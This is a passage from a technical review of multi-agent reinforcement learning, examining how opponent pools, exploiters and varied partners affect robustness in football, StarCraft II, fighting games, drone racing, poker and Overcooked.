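The current self gets a large share because many stored models are too weak to teach the agent much. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) found that, in a card game, an agent trained with PPO against its current self won 43.5% of games against the strongest scripted opponent, compared with 40.6% for one trained against its stored versions. However, in *ShuttleArena* (2026), which used a simulated badminton game, training kept producing visible gains for longer when opponents were drawn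 from a broader range of versions. The games differ in many ways, so it's hard to say which result is the better guide to football.

### How often the main agent meets an explorer

Each pool's share of games is proportional to its size, so the main agent's old versions can leave few games for the explorers. The main agent's short-term pool holds up to 100 models, and its long-term pool grows by two a day, reaching 140 by the end of the 70-day project. Together, these pools can hold up to 240 models, none of them explorers.

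Sun and colleagues don't report the explorers' share of games, or how often the evaluator promoted new models. For a rough estimate, suppose it promoted three models from each role every week, the pools kept them all, and a model counts once in each pool that holds it. After ten weeks, the superior pool would have 30 models, the different-policy pool 60 and the different-method pool 90. Of the 420 entries in all five pools, 90 would be explorers, with 60 entries for policy explorers, which appear in both shared pools, and 30 for method explorers. Ignoring difficulty, the main agent would play an explorer in 0.4 × 90/420, or about 9%, of its games, and a method explorer in about 3%. With daily promotions, these figures would be 17% and 6%.

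The preference for difficult opponents can't correct this imbalance because it works only within a pool. In the weekly example, the two shared pools together get 14% of games. Even if explorers beat the main agent every time and displaced the other models in those pools, they could never get more than that 14%. That would be a small share of games, given that the explorers used two-thirds of the project's computing.

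A designer could avoid the problem by reserving a fixed share of games for unusual opponents, regardless of how many old versions the system stores. For example, *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reserves 25% of games for a league of 20 varied policies.

### Prioritised fictitious self-play

The football system's preference for difficult opponents resembles a method from AlphaStar, the 2019 StarCraft II system. An older technique, fictitious self-play, trains an agent against all its past versions with equal probability. That prevents cycling, but Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, point out that it wastes many games on opponents the agent almost always beats. They introduced prioritised fictitious self-play, which draws stored opponent B with probability

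f(x_B) / Σ f(x_C),

where x_B is the agent's win rate against B, and the sum covers every stored opponent C. The designer chooses the weighting function f. AlphaStar normally uses f(x) = (1 − x)^p, which favours opponents that beat the agent, and a larger p makes the preference stronger. For agents that are struggling, it uses f(x) = x(1 − x), which favours opponents of about equal strength.

Models A, B and C from the earlier example show how much the choice matters. The agent's average scores against them are 0.85, 0.60 and 0.40, counting a draw as half a win.

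| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Football system's softmax | 13% | 30% | 58% |
| (1 − x)^½ | 22% | 35% | 43% |
| 1 − x | 13% | 35% | 52% |
| (1 − x)² | 4% | 29% | 66% |
| x(1 − x) | 21% | 40% | 40% |

For these three opponents, the softmax is close to AlphaStar's rule with p = 1. The two rules differ more in a large pool of mostly easy opponents. Suppose an agent always beats 99 models and always loses to one. AlphaStar's usual rule gives that one model all of the pool's games, because opponents that always lose have zero weight. Under the softmax, the hardest possible opponent has only 28 times the weight of the easiest, so the model gets 22% of the games. Vinyals and colleagues chose their rule partly so that the agent couldn't ignore a rare but effective counter-strategy, which is what a designer hopes to get from an explorer.

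If an opponent's weight is zero, the agent stops playing it and can forget how to beat it, while the recorded win rate stays the same. AlphaStar runs extra matches to keep its records up to date. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) uses the x(1 − x) rule, based on the last 32 games against each opponent, but spreads 10% of the selection probability evenly over the whole pool.

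Vinyals and colleagues also tested how to combine an agent's current version with its stored versions as opponents, in a simplified system with only main agents. They measured each agent's Elo rating against a set of test opponents, and measured forgetting as the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Training opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
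|---|---|---|
| Current self only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritised | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half current self, half prioritised | 1,540 | 71% |

Playing its current self made the agent strong, and playing old versions kept it from forgetting. The even mixture did both, though its rating was only slightly higher than pure self-play's. Designers still choose quite different mixtures. In *FootsiesGym* (2026), a benchmark based on a fighting game, the agent plays its current self 80% of the time and chooses among its old versions with the (1 − x)^½ rule.

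In *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gavin and Bronz (2026) trained three simulated drones with nets to catch a fourth. Each side played its opponent's latest version half the time and otherwise chose a stored version with the (1 − x)² rule. Drones often crash, and an opponent that defeats itself isn't useful to train against, so Gavin and Bronz replaced a simple win rate with a different score. The pursuers got 1 if the target crashed, 0 if it escaped or a pursuer crashed, and a value in between for a catch, with faster catches scoring higher. Targets that kept crashing therefore counted as easy, and the pursuers rarely trained against them.

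The pursuers then faced a target that followed fixed rules. Pursuers trained with the prioritised method caught it in 88.1% of episodes, compared with 69.3% for pursuers trained only against the latest target. Against a target that had learned by fleeing rule-based pursuers, the figures were 91.3% and 62.5%. Neither group had met these targets in training, so this is fairly direct evidence that stored opponents help with unfamiliar ones. However, the stored targets were all earlier versions of a single learning agent, so the gain did not require explorers.

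### AlphaStar's exploiters

AlphaStar adds agents, called exploiters, to find weaknesses. Its league, which consists of all its stored and training agents, has a main agent for each of StarCraft's three races, or playable sides. Each main agent has one main exploiter and two league exploiters. All these agents use the same learning algorithm but differ in which opponents they play, when the system stores a copy of them, and whether it resets them.

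A main exploiter tries to beat the current main agents. If it wins less than 20% of the time, it practises on older versions of them that are nearer its own level. When it beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or runs out of time, the system stores a copy and resets the exploiter to the network that imitates human players. A league exploiter plays the whole league, looking for a strategy that no agent in it can beat. The system stores copies of it under a similar 70% rule, with a 25% chance of resetting it each time it stores one.

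Once an exploiter has found a winning strategy, training gives it no incentive to find another, so resetting it encourages a new search. The strategy it finds can be poor in general, because the exploiter has to beat only its targets.

Main agents are never reset. They spend 35% of their games in self-play and 50% against the whole league, with opponents chosen by the prioritised rule. The other 15% are against past main exploiters and old main agents that they can no longer beat. Unlike the football system, AlphaStar therefore reserves games for the opponents most likely to expose a weakness. Over 44 days of training, the league grew to almost 900 stored players.

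In the simplified system, adding main exploiters raised the main agent's Elo rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The test opponents included 20 league exploiters from the full system, and this may have favoured agents that trained against exploiters. But they also included 17 agents that Vinyals and colleagues had trained without exploiters to follow particular strategies, so the gain probably isn't entirely due to familiarity with exploiters.

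### Telling exploiters where to look

The main exploiters did worse against the main agents as training went on. Vinyals and colleagues took this as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. Huang, Wu and colleagues, in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023), instead explain that the exploiters had stopped finding weaknesses that were still there. In AlphaStar's published games against people, strong players beat it easily with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, an early attack with gun towers. The second explanation seems at least partly right, since a robust agent shouldn't lose to an attack that human players already know.

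Huang and colleagues' system, ROA-Star, therefore tells most of its exploiters which strategy to attempt. They took 193 strategies from human games, each consisting mainly of the first 20 buildings and units that a player made. At each reset, an exploiter has a 20% chance of searching freely, as in AlphaStar. Otherwise, it becomes one of two new types:

- An exploitative exploiter (30%) starts as a copy of the main agent and practises one of the strategies with which the main agent wins most often. It looks for small weaknesses in how the main agent handles its favourite kinds of game.
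- An explorative exploiter (50%) starts from the network that imitates people and practises a strategy that the main agent carries out poorly. It looks for whole plans that the main agent has never learned to face.

Getting an agent to follow an unfamiliar plan was difficult. AlphaStar's reward for following a strategy measured the overall difference between the planned and actual lists of buildings and units, so an exploiter could earn much of it by making the common items and leaving out the ones that defined the strategy. ROA-Star rewards each correct item only until the first mistake, and adds a training term that pushes the agent towards the item it missed. When Huang and colleagues tried six rarely used strategies, exploiters trained with the old reward never made the last item on the list, while those trained with the new method made it 50% to 80% of the time if they had completed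 every earlier step. A policy explorer rewarded for a particular style could also earn much of its reward without adopting the features that define that style.

Huang and colleagues trained several main agents for five days each, then measured robustness as each agent's lowest win rate against any saved version of the others. This rate was 6% for their reproduction of AlphaStar, 12% when exploiters followed randomly chosen strategies, and 21% with the two new types of exploiter. The full system reached 50%, but it also trains agents to predict and scout the opponent's strategy, so the exploiters account for only part of the improvement.

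Three professional players then played 20 games each against ROA-Star, on one map and with one race. ROA-Star won 10, 12 and 10 games respectively. Against each player, it did better at first and then declined as the player studied it. It remained competitive, but people could still find weaknesses that 50 days of training against exploiters had not removed.

### Using the main agent's own estimates

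Exploiters are also slow to train. Each one usually starts again from scratch, while the main agent it has to beat keeps improving. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, speed this up with information that the designer already has. The main agent's network estimates how well the main agent is likely to do from any position, so a move that lowers this estimate is probably a good one for the exploiter. They add this information to the exploiter's reward:

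r′ = r − αγ max Q(s′, a),

where r is the ordinary reward, s′ is the position after the exploiter's move, and max Q is the main agent's estimate for its best available action there. The constant α sets how much the estimate counts. The extra term disappears when the game ends.

Bairamian and colleagues tested the method in For Honor, a sword-fighting video game from Ubisoft, where some of them work. A win earns 10, a loss earns −10, and α is 0.01. If one move leaves the main agent's estimate at +5 and another lowers it to −5, the second earns the exploiter about 0.1 more. That difference is small compared with the reward for a win, but it comes immediately. They also subtract a constant so that the extra term is never positive, because otherwise an exploiter in a winning position might collect more reward by prolonging the game than by finishing it.

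The estimate is least reliable for strategies the main agent has never faced, which are the ones an exploiter most needs it for. In the board game Connect 4, an exploiter that relied entirely on a weak opponent's estimates failed to learn, but one that gave them a small weight learned faster than an ordinary exploiter.

In just over 100 hours of training in For Honor, the new method produced 16 exploiters that beat their target at least 85% of the time, compared with 13 for the ordinary method. The main agent trained with the new exploiters won 80% of its duels against the one trained with ordinary exploiters.

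Bairamian and colleagues also tried two simpler changes to the exploiters' reward, similar to those that define policy explorers. Aggressive exploiters earned reward for each hit they landed, and defensive exploiters lost reward for each hit they took. The main agent trained against the aggressive exploiters beat the ordinary main agent in 76% of duels, but the one trained against the defensive exploiters won only 33%. Changing the reward can therefore help almost as much as the new method or make the main agent worse, and it isn't obvious in advance which will happen. These figures compare only the best of three runs for each method, so some of the differences may be due to luck.

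### Seeking weaknesses or seeking difference

An exploiter is rewarded for beating the main agent or the league, so if it succeeds, it has found something the main agent needs to learn. A football explorer plays 60% of its games against itself and would develop its own style even if the main agent had no weaknesses. Many of the differences in its play may therefore be harmless to the main agent and teach it little. But an explorer can also prepare the main agent for ways of playing that an exploiter would ignore because they don't win.

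In practice, the roles of exploiter and explorer overlap. AlphaStar's exploiters tried different combinations of units much faster than its main agents did, although they were not rewarded for variety. ROA-Star's explorative exploiters are close to policy explorers, since they have an additional input and a reward for an unusual style, but they still train against the main agent or its league. The football system's sampling rule also moves explorers towards the exploiter's role, because within a pool, a stored explorer that always loses to the main agent gets about a fifth as many games as an evenly matched one, however unusual its play.

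The distinction between exploiters and explorers matters more when the co-player is a partner. In the corridor, an exploiter trained to lower the main agent's score would learn to cause collisions, which would teach the main agent nothing about getting past someone who also wants to get through. An explorer that always goes left is still trying to cooperate, and a main agent that usually goes right can learn from it.

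## What the evidence shows against unfamiliar opponents

The best evidence for the football system comes from the 2022 Football AI Competition, held at the IEEE Conference on Games, where Sun and colleagues won both the five-a-side and eleven-a-side tracks. The other entrants had built their agents independently, so the main agent had never played them in training. None of the project's other tests used outside opponents.

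The victories show that the whole system was better than its rivals, but not that the explorers were the reason. Sun and colleagues also had 70 days of training on a fairly large cluster, a more detailed input than the simulator's standard one, and practice scenarios for set pieces. They entered no control agent, such as one trained with everything except the explorers. Few teams published their code, as Song, Jiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios*, so it is also hard to compare the method with those of other entrants. Because one program controls the whole team, its players never had an unfamiliar teammate, even in the competition.

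A football agent can also win matches and still handle some situations strangely. Samvelyan placed the players and the ball at random on the pitch to look for situations that TiZero, another strong football agent, played badly. In one, TiZero's attacker could have reached the ball before the goalkeeper but ran backwards. A different policy ran to the ball from the same position and scored. Such a position might never come up in a competition.

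### Whether the agent adapts to its opponent

Sun and colleagues wanted the main agent to play in varied ways as well as to win. In their 100-match comparison of four agents, the main agent scored the most goals but did not shoot, pass or hold the ball the most. They suggest this may reflect a balanced and varied style, but it may also just reflect better finishing. An average over 100 matches doesn't show whether an agent switches between several styles or always plays in the same moderate one, and all the matches were against the same opponent.

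Sun and colleagues' maps of player positions are more informative because the opponent varied. The final five-a-side agent played ten matches against each of eight stored models, which came from different roles and stages of training. Its players stayed mostly near their own goal against two of the models, gathered at both ends of the pitch against three, and moved towards midfield against the other three. The researchers conclude that the agent uses different strategies against different opponents.

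However, the maps don't show whether the main agent chose its positions or the opponent forced it into them. Players' positions depend heavily on where the ball is, and a strong attack pushes almost any team back towards its own goal. The agent also receives no information about earlier play, so it can't recognise an opponent by its habits and can respond only to the current situation, including the score and the time left. That may be enough to play well. All eight opponents also came from the agent's own training system.

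### Adding one pool at a time

Sun and colleagues tested the explorers most directly by changing which stored opponents the main agent could play. They took six copies of a model that had trained for a month with the full system and trained each for another 48 hours with a different set of opponent pools. They then compared the copies' Elo ratings.

| Pools available to the copy | Rating compared with the row above |
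|---|---|
| None (current self only) | – |
| Short-term | Higher |
| Short-term and long-term | Lower |
| Short-term, long-term and superior | Higher |
| The same, plus different-policy | Higher |
| All five | Higher |

Explorers are added in the last two rows, and the rating rose both times. This is consistent with explorers helping, but other explanations are possible.

The two shared pools also contain the main agent's best versions, so adding them gives the agent more games against strong versions of itself, as well as games against explorers.

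The new shared pools also take games away from the long-term pool, which had lowered the rating. After a month, the long-term pool would hold about 60 models and the short-term pool 100. Suppose again that the evaluator promotes three models from each role every week. After four weeks, the superior pool would hold 12 models, the different-policy pool 24 and the different-method pool 36. Adding the shared pools would then cut the long-term pool's share of all games from about 14% (0.4 × 60/172) to about 10% (0.4 × 60/232). Some of the improvement may therefore come from playing fewer games against weak old models, and any other strong opponents would have had the same effect.

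Adding a pool of explorers changed the number, strength and variety of the opponents at once. A fairer test would have compared the explorers with the same number of equally strong models from a separate self-play run. If the explorers still led to a higher rating, their different styles would be the likely reason.

The test also provides little evidence about the long-term value of explorers, because it lasted only 48 hours, about 3% of the project's 70 days. Sun and colleagues trained only one model for each set of pools, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Even the copy that used only self-play had already trained with explorers for a month and may have kept much of what it learned, which could make explorers look less useful than they are. On the other hand, each copy had the same number of processors for playing matches, so the self-play copy did not get the extra computing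 that a designer would save by not training explorers.

Finally, the ratings came from matches among the project's own models, so a higher rating means that a copy did better against those models. It is much weaker evidence of how the copy would do against an opponent that someone else built.

### Why they kept the long-term pool

Sun and colleagues think the long-term pool lowered the rating because it contains weak early models that use up training time. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* found a similar drop in performance with two learning algorithms. With one of them, Monte Carlo Q-learning, the agent won 32.5% of games against its hardest test opponent after training against its current self, but 28.8% after training against its stored versions.

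Sun and colleagues kept the pool despite the lower rating. They had noticed that an agent that only runs forward with the ball sometimes does well against higher-rated models. Weak early models may play in similarly crude ways, and a main agent that stops practising against them could forget how to counter such play.

This is a reasonable decision, but it makes the rest of the evidence harder to interpret. If a pool can make the agent more robust while lowering its rating, a higher rating doesn't necessarily mean the agent has become more robust. Sun and colleagues could have checked robustness by testing each copy against a set of crude strategies, but they report only the ratings.

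### When an unusual opponent makes the agent worse

Sun and colleagues changed other parts of the training in another set of 48-hour tests. The rating fell when they chose stored opponents at random instead of favouring difficult ones, and when they removed the practice scenarios. It fell slightly when they blocked actions that seemed pointless, but the starting model had learned without this restriction and may have needed more time to adjust.

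Using the simulator's built-in team as the opponent in 10% of games lowered the rating considerably. Replays showed that the agent had learned to rely on simple tricks, such as scoring from a side pass, which worked against the built-in team but gave no advantage against other trained models. The built-in team follows hand-written rules, so it probably plays less like the main agent than any of the explorers do. Its poor result therefore suggests that unfamiliar play alone isn't enough to make an opponent useful.

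Song and colleagues had the same problem in a separate project on eleven-a-side football, and they worked out in more detail how it happens. They began by building a population of policies with varied rewards. For each set of rewards, they used a method called policy-space response oracles, which works as follows:

1. Play the existing policies against each other and record the results in a table.
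2. Calculate a mixture of these policies that is in equilibrium, which means that no policy in the table does better than break even against it on average.
3. Train a new policy against that mixture, add it to the population and repeat.

To save time, Song and colleagues started each new policy as a copy of the previous one. Policies trained this way tend to have similar styles, so they repeated the whole process with different rewards. One reward encouraged players to stay close to their opponents, which led to a high-pressure defence. They kept the best policy from each run. These policies are much like policy explorers, except that they came from separate runs instead of training alongside a main agent.

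When the population included the built-in team, the policies ended up with the same style whatever the rewards were. The built-in team doesn't always detect when its players are offside. An agent can therefore move its whole team into the opponent's half, win a free kick when an opposing player is caught offside, and charge at the goal. In one run, the 16th policy had started to defend and lost to the built-in team, and the 17th gave up defending and won.

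The built-in team was flawed, but it attacked well enough to score against a policy that had only partly learned to defend. Small departures from the offside trick therefore led to worse results, and training pushed the policy back to the trick. Song and colleagues replaced the built-in team in the population with the best policies from other runs.

They also found that training against the right opponent could teach the agent a style that rewards could not. The agent made unnecessary passes when they rewarded passing, and avoided passing when they penalised losing the ball. But an agent that trained against a high-pressure team learned to pass well, even though its rewards depended only on goals scored and conceded. This is fairly good evidence for the basic idea behind explorers, that an opponent's style can change what the main agent learns.

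Song and colleagues' results don't show that the resulting agent copes better with unfamiliar opponents. They compared their final policies with each other and with the built-in team, but not with outside agents or with a policy trained without the varied population. In the last stage of the project, they trained exploiters against each new main agent, and the exploiters kept finding ways to beat it, usually within a day or two.

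### Learning to recognise flawed opponents

Researchers at Delft University of Technology deliberately included flawed opponents in their work on *AlphaExploitem*, the 2026 poker system. An equilibrium strategy in two-player poker doesn't lose on average, but an agent has to discover a flawed opponent's mistakes to win more from that opponent.

The agent therefore receives a record of its earlier hands against the same opponent. The researchers trained it on two small poker games, Kuhn and Leduc. In Leduc, one of the hand-written training opponents raises 95% of the time and another folds 95% of the time. They then tested the agent against hand-written opponents it had not played before, both with the record and with it hidden. The table shows its average winnings per hand in big blinds, the standard unit of betting.

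| Game and information available | Opponents from training | Unseen opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Leduc, with earlier hands | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| Leduc, earlier hands hidden | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Kuhn, with earlier hands | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Kuhn, earlier hands hidden | 0.09 | 0.03 |

In Leduc, the agent did as well against the unseen opponents as against those from training. It also came close to breaking even against an equilibrium strategy, so learning to exploit mistakes had not made it much easier to beat. In Kuhn, the agent won less against unseen opponents, partly because one of them plays an equilibrium strategy and makes no mistakes to exploit.

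Most of the unseen opponents in Leduc were fairly familiar, because the researchers made them by combining or adjusting the styles used in training. For example, one raises 75% of the time, while a training opponent raises 95% of the time. Almost all the test opponents also follow fixed probabilities, whereas a person would probably notice a losing habit and change it. The researchers did not test the agent against people.

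The results with hidden hands suggest why flawed opponents helped here but not in football. Most of the benefit seems to have come from telling opponents apart. Without the record, the agent won about as much in Leduc as a simpler agent that had trained only against its own league, which won about 0.5 per hand against the familiar opponents. This comparison may exaggerate the record's effect, because the agent had learned to rely on it and then had to play without it.

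The football system's main agent has no such record. If a side pass works against the built-in team but not against other teams, the agent can't first identify which kind of team it is facing and then decide whether to use the pass. Training against the built-in team may therefore change how it plays against everyone. Sun and colleagues gave one explorer information about earlier play, but they did not test whether the main agent would have gained more from the explorers if it had the same information.

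### A mixed league in drone racing

A drone-racing study, *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, comes close to the comparison missing from the football project. Researchers from the University of Zurich and Google DeepMind trained small racing drones in simulation against several sets of opponents. One method used only the drone's own earlier versions. Another, called league-play, added a fixed league of 20 other policies. Both used the same learning algorithm and type of network.

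Four of the 20 league policies had learned to fly the course alone as fast as possible and received no information about other drones. The other 16 came from various stages in the training of four drones that had learned together. These policies do much the same job as explorers, although they finished training before the main agent started.

The researchers ran 64,000 simulated four-drone races, drawing the drones from 20 policies, four from each of five training methods. They measured how much of a three-lap race each drone completed before crashing. Drones that had trained only against their own earlier versions completed about 80% on average, with an average lap time of 5.06 seconds. League-play drones completed more than those from any other method and were also faster, at 4.96 seconds. Drones that had trained alone were slightly faster still, at 4.93 seconds, and won the most races,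 but they failed to finish most of the races they entered. League-play is therefore the better method only if finishing reliably matters as well as winning.

This is stronger evidence for training against varied opponents than the football ratings, but the test favoured league-play because two of the five methods that supplied test opponents had also supplied the league. The league-play drones had therefore practised against reckless drones that ignored everyone else, while the self-play drones had probably had much less practice against such behaviour. The researchers don't say whether the test reused any of the league policies. The result mainly shows that agents do better when they have practised against the kinds of opponent they later meet.

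The researchers also raced each drone against copies of itself, gradually increasing the number of drones. With four, as in training, the league-play and self-play drones both completed about 90% of the race. With more, the league-play drones did better, although they completed only 56% on average when there were eight. Copies of a league-play drone don't fly like the reckless drones in the league, so practice against similar opponents can't easily explain this result. Training with the league seems to have made the drone better at flying in crowded conditions generally.

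The four drones that had learned together almost never collided with each other, because each had learned to take a different line around the course. But when copies of one drone raced each other, they all tried to take the same line and completed only about 60% of the race. As in the corridor, each drone had learned a convention that worked only with its training partners. Racing is partly a problem of coordination, because the drones compete for position but all benefit from avoiding crashes.

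The researchers also raced real drones against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss national champion. In five races against one league-play drone, Schaepper completed 53% of the race on average, while the drone always finished. In four races against three league-play drones, he completed 58% on average and the drones completed 92%. He finished behind all the drones in every race except one, in which two drones collided and he came second.

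The drones coped with an unfamiliar human opponent despite never having trained with a person. It is unclear whether the league helped, because Schaepper never raced a drone trained only against its own versions. He was usually behind and crashed while trying to catch up, and a drone that is well ahead has little need to anticipate what a person will do. The drones also received everyone's position from a motion-capture system, while Schaepper flew by his drone's camera view. With only one pilot and nine races, it is hard to say how the drones would do against people who fly differently.

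### New exploiters still beat league-trained agents

An agent can succeed against a range of opponents and still have serious weaknesses. *FightLadder* (2024) tested this in the fighting game Street Fighter II, with both players controlling the same character. The researchers trained agents with several methods, including a league modelled on AlphaStar's. They froze the best agent from each method and trained a new exploiter against it until the exploiter stopped improving.

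The table gives separate results for agents that start on the left and on the right of the screen. The exploiter's win rate would be about 50% against an agent with no weaknesses.

| Training opponents | Training steps, millions | Elo rating | New exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current opponent only | 46 / 46 | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |
| All past versions equally | 262 / 244 | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
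| Policy-space response oracles | 176 / 161 | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
| League with exploiters | 647 / 630 | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |

On the left side, the league-trained agent was rated 600 points higher than the agent trained only against its current opponent. Yet a new exploiter beat the league-trained agent almost as often as it beat the other agent. Some of the rating difference may come from longer training, since the league used about 14 times as many steps.

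An exploiter is an unusually demanding opponent because it can practise against the same frozen agent for as long as it needs, whereas a stranger in a competition has only a few matches. An agent that loses to an exploiter 94% of the time therefore wouldn't necessarily lose to most unfamiliar opponents.

But the league's exploiters had apparently missed some weaknesses that people could find without training a network. People could beat the trained agents fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as defending and using low kicks at the right moment. The game's built-in fighter also had a higher rating than most of the trained agents.

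These results are from 2024, and a larger league or a better search for weaknesses might improve on them. *Reinforcement Learning*, a Princeton thesis (Ding, 2026), includes the same experiment and still describes closing this gap as a challenge for future research.

### Strong play without varied opponents

Some agents have beaten skilled people after training without explorers or stored opponents. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent for an online strategy game that trained only against its current self, with a reward only at the end of each game. It also cites Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, in which a single learning agent reached superhuman level. These agents had not trained against their human opponents, so varied training opponents are not always necessary in competitive games. This is consistent with von Neumann's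 result for two-player zero-sum games.

How much an agent needs varied opponents may depend on how much the opponent's choices affect what the agent should do. *PillagerBench* (2025) gives a small example from two team games in Minecraft. An agent built on a language model played repeatedly against a copy of itself, and the researchers tested it at intervals against several built-in opponents. In Mushroom War, its average result improved from 8 points behind to 1.8 points behind after 15 games of self-play. In Dash & Dine, its average result worsened from 3 points ahead to 5.2 points behind after 20 games.

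The researchers' explanation is that an opponent's strategy has little effect on a team's own task in Mushroom War, so what the agent had learned about working efficiently still applied against any opponent. In Dash & Dine, the opponent's strategy matters much more, and the agent had adapted to playing against itself. They repeated the experiment only three times, so the exact figures are uncertain. But if the explanation is right, explorers should be most useful in games like Dash & Dine, where a plan that works against one opponent can fail against another.

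## Varying rewards, inputs, algorithms and skill one at a time

A co-player's strategy matters even more in cooperative games. Researchers studying them usually change one thing about the training partners at a time, such as their rewards or skill, so the effect of each kind of variety is easier to see than in the football system.

### Training the partners first

Most of these methods have two stages. In the first, the designer trains a set of partners, usually by self-play in separate runs, and then freezes them. In the second, the main agent plays each episode with a randomly chosen partner, and only the main agent learns. If Π is the set of partners, training looks for the policy π that maximises

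the average of J(π, σ) over all partners σ in Π.

Freezing the partners keeps the group from settling on one convention. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) explains that agents that learn together in a cooperative game tend to end up playing the same way, so the result is much like self-play. Frozen partners don't change how they play, so the main agent has to adapt to them.

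An earlier comparison supports this order of training. *Investigating Partner Diversification Methods in Cooperative Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul, 2020) found that two widely used methods, partner sampling and population-based training, did not reliably produce diverse partners in fully cooperative games. Charakorn and colleagues found that training the partners separately beforehand was simple and worked well. They judged the methods by cross-play and by the agents' performance in improvised teams.

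The main agent also needs a way to tell its partners apart. Suppose half the partners in the corridor always go left and half always go right. If the two players pass only once, the main agent averages 0.5 whatever it does, and varied training can't help. If they pass ten times in an episode, it can guess the first time and then copy the partner's side, for an average of 9.5 out of 10. The main agent's network therefore usually has a memory of the current episode. The value function, which is used only during training, can receive the partner's identity directly, which makes learning more stable.

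### Overcooked, the usual test

Most of the experiments use a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, which Micah Carroll and colleagues turned into a research test in 2019. Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out on a grid. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still or interact with whatever is in front of it. The cooks put three ingredients in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, collect it on a plate and take it to a serving area. Both then receive the same reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) uses a version in which an episode lasts 400 steps and an onion soup earns 20 points, so a score of 160 means eight soups.

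The kitchens require different kinds of coordination. In Coordination Ring, the cooks walk around a narrow loop and block each other if they go in opposite directions. In Counter Circuit, the quickest method is to pass onions across a central counter, which works only if the other cook picks them up. Each cook can see the whole kitchen, so failures usually come from misjudging the partner rather than missing information.

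### Different seeds and different levels of skill

Strouse and colleagues' method, fictitious co-play, is the simplest version of the two-stage recipe and the one that later researchers most often compare with their own. They trained 32 agents in self-play, changing only the random seed, and saved three versions of each:

- the untrained network, which acts more or less at random
- the version that first reached half of its final reward
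- the fully trained version

The main agent then trained with all 96 partners. Different seeds produce different conventions, and the saved versions provide different levels of skill without extra training. A main agent whose partners are all experts can learn to wait for a plate an expert would always bring. With an untrained partner, waiting earns no reward, so the main agent has to learn to do the whole job itself and to get around a cook in the way.

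Strouse and colleagues tested how much each part of the training method contributes. They removed the two earlier versions of each partner and, separately, varied the partners' networks, giving some a memory and some much wider layers. The table shows the average number of soups delivered per episode in five kitchens.

| Training partners | With a human proxy | With unseen self-play agents | With untrained agents |
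|---|---|---|---|
| All three versions | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| Final versions only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| All three versions, varied networks | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |
| Final versions only, varied networks | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |

Varying the training partners' skill helped far more than varying their networks, which helped only when the earlier versions were missing. Some of the benefit was predictable, because a third of the training partners were untrained networks like those in the last column, and the unseen self-play agents also included some at earlier stages of training. The training partners included no human proxies, so the improvement with human proxies, from 4.7 to 10.6, is better evidence that practice with weak partners carries over to a different kind of partner.

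Removing the earlier versions also reduced the number of partners from 96 to 32, but this probably wasn't the main reason for the drop. When Yu and colleagues doubled their own set of partners from 36 to 72, scores with human proxies hardly changed.

It isn't obvious how unskilled the weakest partners should be. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) assumes that people have at least basic skill, and so uses partner versions that reached 35%, 70% and 100% of the best reward. This leaves out untrained partners, which may be a mistake if the agent will meet complete beginners.

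Relying on seeds also leaves the choice of conventions to chance. In the task with four agents and four destinations, 32 runs would on average include only about 18 of the 24 possible conventions, even if each were equally likely. Kang and colleagues found that fictitious co-play scored 236 in cross-play on this task. That was better than self-play's 77 but far below the 987 that fictitious co-play scored with copies of itself.

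### Random rewards can uncover missing strategies

Every partner in fictitious co-play learns from the same reward, so some sensible strategies may never appear, however many seeds the designer uses. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) shows why with the stag hunt, a classic game in which two hunters each choose between a stag and a hare. Each scores 4 if both choose the stag and 1 if both choose the hare. If they choose differently, the one who chose the hare scores 3 and the other scores −10.

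Suppose the other hunter chooses the stag with probability q. Choosing the stag earns 4q − 10(1 − q) on average, and choosing the hare earns 3q + (1 − q). The stag is better only if q is above 11/12, or about 92%. If both agents start below that level, training pushes both towards the hare. When starting probabilities are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, this happens in (11/12)², or 84%, of runs. At most 16% of runs can therefore find the solution that is best for both players, and a larger penalty makes this outcome rarer.

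Tang and colleagues' remedy, reward randomisation, is to train agents in many versions of the game with different payoffs, then test the resulting strategies in the original. In some versions, hunting the stag is easy to learn. They proved that if each payoff is a random number between −1 and 1, the chance that at least one of N versions leads to the stag strategy is at least 1 − 0.6^N, which is above 99% for ten versions.

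A longer game has too many situations for a designer to randomise the reward in each one. Tang and colleagues therefore write the reward as a weighted sum of a few events,

R_w = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_mφ_m,

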